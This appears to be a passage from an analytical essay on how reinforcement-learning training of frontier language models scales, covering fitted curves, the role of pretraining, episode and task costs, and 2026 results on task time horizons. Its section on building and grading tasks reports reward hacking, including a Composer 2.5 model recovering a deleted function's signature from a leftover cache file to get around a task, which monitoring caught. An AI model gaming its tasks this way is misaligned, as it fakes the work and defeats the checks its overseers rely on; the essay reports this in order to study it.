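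R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A method can be efficient, with a small C_mid or a large B, and still have a low ceiling.

The study's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half and had a ceiling of 0.645. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so another tenfold increase in compute could add at most the remaining 2%.

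Other changes raised the ceiling itself:

| Training setup | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-weight model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches of attempts | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final scores, so a developer that compared methods only on short runs could choose the wrong one. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Judging by three repeated runs, differences of less than about 0.02 in the ceiling could be due to chance.

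The ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model trained on one fixed set of problems. OpenAI and xAI can add new problems, build new environments or start from a better model, any of which could change the ceiling. The experiment's 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips come to roughly 5e22 to 2e23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 5 to 20% of peak speed. Even the lower outside estimate for Grok 4's RL, 6e25 FLOP, is at least 300 times larger.

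### Does the line bend?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a simpler pattern. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on 50,000 mathematics problems, using between about 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute cut a model's error rate by a constant percentage:

log L = −k log C + E

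Here L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, C is compute, and k and E depend on the model's size. For example, if k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut errors by about 21%. A model that fails half the problems would then fail 40% after one such increase and 32% after two. Larger models had a higher k and so learned more efficiently, but this advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion weights.

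In the same study, a 7-billion-weight model could train on the same problems up to 25 times with almost no loss in performance, while 100 repetitions caused overfitting. A shortage of new problems may therefore limit RL later than a simple count suggests. However, training on mathematics raised coding and science scores only slightly, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Rapid improvement in the subject a model trains on can therefore overstate its gain in general ability.

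A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until training goes further. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to the first 200 RL steps of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly, but after that the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. If a curve that fits well can fail when compute doubles, Ord's extrapolation by a factor of a million is very uncertain, and the true returns could be lower or higher than his straight line implies.

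Larger developers have reported long runs without such a bend. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that performance in mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering rose steadily with the logarithm of training over many thousands of RL steps. The model uses 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion weights for each token and was not trained on reasoning traces before RL began. It finished with 97.0% on AIME 2025, which leaves almost no room for further gains on that test.

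Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has a similar curve, with RL compute measured in steps. If the model's attempts grow longer during training, later steps use more compute, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps would flatten when plotted against FLOP.

RL also made each token more useful for at least part of Meta's training, which complicates the view that RL helps mainly through longer outputs. Meta penalised the model for thinking too long. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to improve further.

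### RL gains depend on pretraining

Ord's slope comes from o1 and o3. The figures Kaplan published for Anthropic give those two models almost the same pretraining loss, so the slope doesn't show how RL would work on a better base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the base model improves. They used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a point only if it found every move of the solution.

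Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to a model's score, as in Ord's charts, but the amount was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. Models with lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter text model trained on mathematics.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same idea in coding. Cursor gave a Qwen coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then ran identical RL on each version. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. The test covered only three versions, but the result agrees with the chess experiments.

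If this holds at the frontier, Ord's slope applies only to base models like the ones used for o1 and o3. Cotra and Denain calculated from OpenAI's published figures that its pretraining loss fell much faster after February 2026, so each tenfold increase in RL compute may have added more capability since then, even without better RL algorithms. Applying the chess result to frontier models is a long extrapolation, since the chess models used about a millionth of the compute of a frontier run.

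Shen and colleagues also estimated from their results that RL's best share of total compute rises with the compute budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. RL took half of Grok 4's compute if xAI's claim that it matched pretraining holds in FLOP, or about 17% on the lower outside estimate. The chess results support scaling pretraining and RL together over putting nearly all new compute into RL, the case in which the compute requirements Ord estimates become prohibitive.

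### Reliability or new abilities?

A model's score on a single attempt, called pass@1, can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it more consistently solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts, this score is called pass@16.

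In the chess experiments, RL raised pass@1 substantially but left pass@16 nearly flat for the larger models. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL. Shen and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised pass@1 while lowering pass@1024, especially in mathematics. The exception was BoxNet, a task their Qwen base model solved in only 3.8% of attempts. After RL on mathematics, the model's BoxNet pass@1 rose to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. RL seems more likely to widen what a model can do on tasks where it rarely succeeds at first.

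Reports from companies are more favourable to RL. Meta found that pass@1 and pass@16 rose together on its training problems. Cursor reported that, on coding tasks held out from training, Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved throughout RL. Cursor's result is more informative, because a model can improve on its training problems by memorising them. But Cursor plotted these scores over the course of training rather than against FLOP, so the plot doesn't show how much they rose with each tenfold increase in compute.

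This difference affects how far Ord's exchange rate applies. If RL only makes a model more reliable, a developer can often get the same result by running the old model more times, provided the developer can recognise the right answer among the attempts. But more attempts can't replace RL that makes new tasks possible, as Cursor's results suggest it does for some coding work. In those cases, comparing RL with inference undervalues RL.

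## Do the costs of RL outrun its gains as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks make RL more expensive because each episode uses more tokens and fewer episodes succeed. Large developers could still afford this in 2026 and have ways to reduce the cost. But none has published both what it spent on training with very long episodes and how much that training improved its model.

### The cost of one task

The compute cost of one task in one training run is the number of tokens per episode multiplied by the price per token and the group size. A developer that uses the task in several runs pays this cost in each one.

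Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, applied this formula to frontier training. They priced tokens at $15 per million, xAI's price for Grok 4 output, and used a group size of 64, taken from DeepSeek-R1. They assumed a developer uses each task five times across research and production runs.

| Tokens per episode | One episode | 64 episodes | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
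| 20,000 (SWE-bench Verified) | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 (frontier RL tasks, August 2025) | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 (forecast for 2026) | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |

The forecast extends Epoch AI's measured trend of transcripts growing about fivefold a year. The forecast seems to have been roughly right, since Cursor wrote in May 2026 that episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

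The $15 price is an opportunity cost. xAI can't sell the compute it uses for training, but this only matters if customers would have bought it. If xAI charges three times what the computation costs, the $480 falls to $160. With a smaller group, such as the eight attempts per problem that Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning, the task would cost $60 per run.

However, the formula leaves out weight updates and everything the model reads. In an analysis of long context windows (how much text a model can take in at once), Epoch AI estimated that a model watching a computer screen reads 10 million tokens in about six hours. At Grok 4's input price of $3 per million tokens, reading them adds $30 per episode, or $1,920 for a group of 64.

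In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 episodes at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. Erdil and colleagues' $480 falls inside that range, but they assumed fewer and much more expensive episodes. At Grok 4's price, $1 buys only about 67,000 output tokens.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that this figure was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run has around 100 steps of around 100 episodes each. Those 10,000 episodes would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Redwood's prices. But one step normally covers many tasks, so most of the episodes would go to other tasks. The objection holds only if a run returns to the same task many times. With a group size of 64, the 25 passes that Tan and colleagues' small model tolerated would mean 1,600 episodes per task.

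### Building and grading tasks

Developers also have to buy or build the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments for a January 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000 for complex software engineering. A simulated website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000, though one such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

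Erdil and colleagues predicted that within a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a cheap, badly made task wastes the expensive compute spent on it. Five months later, the prices given in the interviews were somewhat lower. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The argument is still sound, because a bad grader ruins all 64 episodes at once.

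A large developer could afford these sums. Buying 200,000 tasks, roughly the scale SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.5, would cost $200 million at $1,000 each, and training on them once would cost another $96 million at $480 each. By comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's projected R&D compute budget for 2026 was around $19 billion.

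Interviewees worried more about quality than price. Their main concern was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the same code. Graders need many rounds of revision to prevent this. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck", because finding experts is easier than managing and checking them.

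Automation makes tasks cheaper but doesn't remove this problem. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the existing tests pass. Composer 2.5 learned to get around some of these tasks. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. Cursor caught such cases with automated monitoring, which adds to the cost of training at this scale.

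### Information per episode

Longer episodes also give the model less information per token. Ord made this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). If a grader only reports pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p, the average information in the score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. At 2% it is only 0.14 bits, because failure is nearly certain in advance. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the episode, so the score carries at most one bit whether the model wrote 10,000 tokens or a million.

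In pretraining, by contrast, a model can learn from every token. Ord estimated that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. RL that yields one bit per 10,000 tokens provides 30,000 times less information per token than the 3-bit figure, and one bit per million tokens is 3 million times less. At $15 per million tokens, each bit costs at least $0.15 in the first case and at least $15 in the second.

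Ord cautioned against reading too much into these ratios. They compare upper limits on what a model can learn, and it may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Some bits are also far more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

This last caveat seems very important. In the example of 200,000 tasks, one run produces 12.8 million episodes and therefore at most 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. RL has greatly improved models' mathematics and coding with what must be very little information compared with pretraining. Ord's explanation is that RL deepens a model's ability at the tasks it practises without giving it the breadth that pretraining does. Tan and colleagues found weak carry-over from mathematics, which fits this explanation. If Ord is right, the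 cost of long episodes will mainly limit how many different skills a developer can train.

Partial credit increases the information per episode. A grader with eight equally likely scores gives up to three bits instead of one. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way, and three bits per million tokens is still very little. But partial credit can also separate better failures from worse ones when all 64 attempts fail.

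A long episode also makes it hard to tell which decisions mattered. If a model makes one bad tool call among hundreds and still finishes the task, its final score hardly changes. Cursor dealt with this in Composer 2.5 by giving feedback at the point of the error. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. The correction applies only to that step, while ordinary RL continues over the whole episode.

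This avoids Ord's one-bit limit, because the model learns from a full set of token probabilities rather than a single score. But something has to recognise the mistake and supply a useful hint. That is easy when a tool is missing and much harder when a research plan looks reasonable and fails weeks later. Cursor didn't publish the cost of the method or how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from it.

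### When success is rare

Training on long episodes takes even more compute when success is rare, because the model needs more attempts to get a success it can learn from. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, chance of succeeding at least once in 64 episodes. In the other 27% of cases, every episode fails, so pass-or-fail grading provides nothing to learn from.

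| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 64 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance | Cost at $7.50 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 | $38 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 29 | $218 |
| 2% | 73% | 149 | $1,118 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | $22,463 |

Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The table shows why, since the cost rises quickly at lower pass rates.

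Longer tasks tend to have lower pass rates because the model has more chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 400-step task only 1.8% of the time. Each attempt at the longer task uses four times as much compute and succeeds about a twentieth as often, so each success takes about 80 times as much compute.

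By the same arithmetic, training on short tasks can help with long ones. If it raises the model's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.75%, the model completes the 400-step task 37% of the time again, and the developer has paid only for short episodes. Interviewees described a similar approach, in which developers mix tasks of varying difficulty, wait for the impossible ones to become learnable, and drop tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time.

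This works only if long tasks need the same skills as short ones, and some evidence suggests that many don't. In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor of the RL company General Reasoning described KellyBench, a test in which models start with a simulated £100,000 and bet on a season of Premier League football, building their own forecasting systems as they go. Every frontier model they tested lost money on average. Chengxi Taylor said models are poor at open-ended strategy because the industry has focused on coding and other procedural tasks, where few solutions are acceptable. But one benchmark can't establish the cause, and people also find betting markets hard to beat.

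### The time limit

Labs can spend more to run more episodes in parallel, but they can't make a single long episode finish much sooner. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that experiments are easy to repeat when models answer instantly and "much harder when they take three hours to respond". Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before choosing the next experiment. Brown called this delay perhaps the strongest case for expecting slow AI progress, according to Epoch AI's long-context analysis.

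Epoch AI also estimates that extending a whole training run beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate of g per year, and a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with, the best length is 1/g years, so faster progress makes it shorter. Epoch's central estimates are threefold annual progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware price-performance, which makes g ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

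A developer could fit about 2,100 rounds of three-hour episodes into 8.6 months, but only 37 rounds of week-long ones. By comparison, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 trained for many thousands of steps.

Developers can update the weights using finished episodes while others continue, though the unfinished ones then come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. General Reasoning found that a lag of up to eight steps was normally acceptable. With week-long episodes, that would allow about 300 updates in 8.6 months, up from 37 but still few. Developers can also train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an unfinished episode is going. The main model can then learn before the episode ends, but it also learns from the critic's mistakes.

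A task that takes a person a week doesn't necessarily take an AI a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The time limit is therefore most serious for work that involves waiting for, say, a laboratory experiment, a customer or another training run.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December, at around a third of the cost. Epoch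 cautioned that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

This fall in costs doesn't show that the fivefold annual growth in episode length is being offset, because it applies to a task that stays the same. It comes partly from smaller models becoming able to do that task. Frontier RL uses the newest model on tasks it can barely do, and developers replace those tasks with harder ones once they become easy. Developers also can't hand the episodes to a cheaper model, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts.

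In Epoch's example, GPT-5.2 used nearly nine times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A developer training GPT-5.2 on harder problems would have paid the higher price per token, but the model's answers might not have been shorter.

Some of the savings do carry over to frontier training. Better chips and more efficient software for generating text make every episode cheaper, and tasks that were difficult last year become cheap to practice on. Falling costs also increase the value of RL after training, because customers pay less over time to use the abilities it produced.

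### Results in 2026

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR expects a model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. With the task suite it introduced in January, METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending.

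No slowdown had appeared by November, when METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

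The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human working times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern holds for longer tasks, each doubling of the horizon would be a larger improvement than the one before.

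These results rule out the simplest pessimistic argument, that the cost of long episodes would stop progress on long tasks by 2026. They don't show that RL became cheap, because METR measures finished models, not what developers spent on them. Other improvements may also account for much of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up.

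Models have progressed less on tasks where RL is hardest to apply. METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic grading, which make similar tasks well suited to RL. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar gap in the company's own work. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, both at 80% success, and finds that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer for the same models. This fits the idea that RL works less well without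 a clear grader, but real work also depends on context that benchmark tasks leave out.

Reports on long-episode RL, including SpaceXAI's on Grok 4.5, don't give the missing cost figures. Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 was better than its predecessor at sustained work, but Cursor had changed the amount of training, the environments and the feedback method at the same time. General Reasoning's talk gave no measured costs or gains for the remedies it proposed. These companies evidently thought long episodes were worth paying for, but they may have paid a lot for each improvement.
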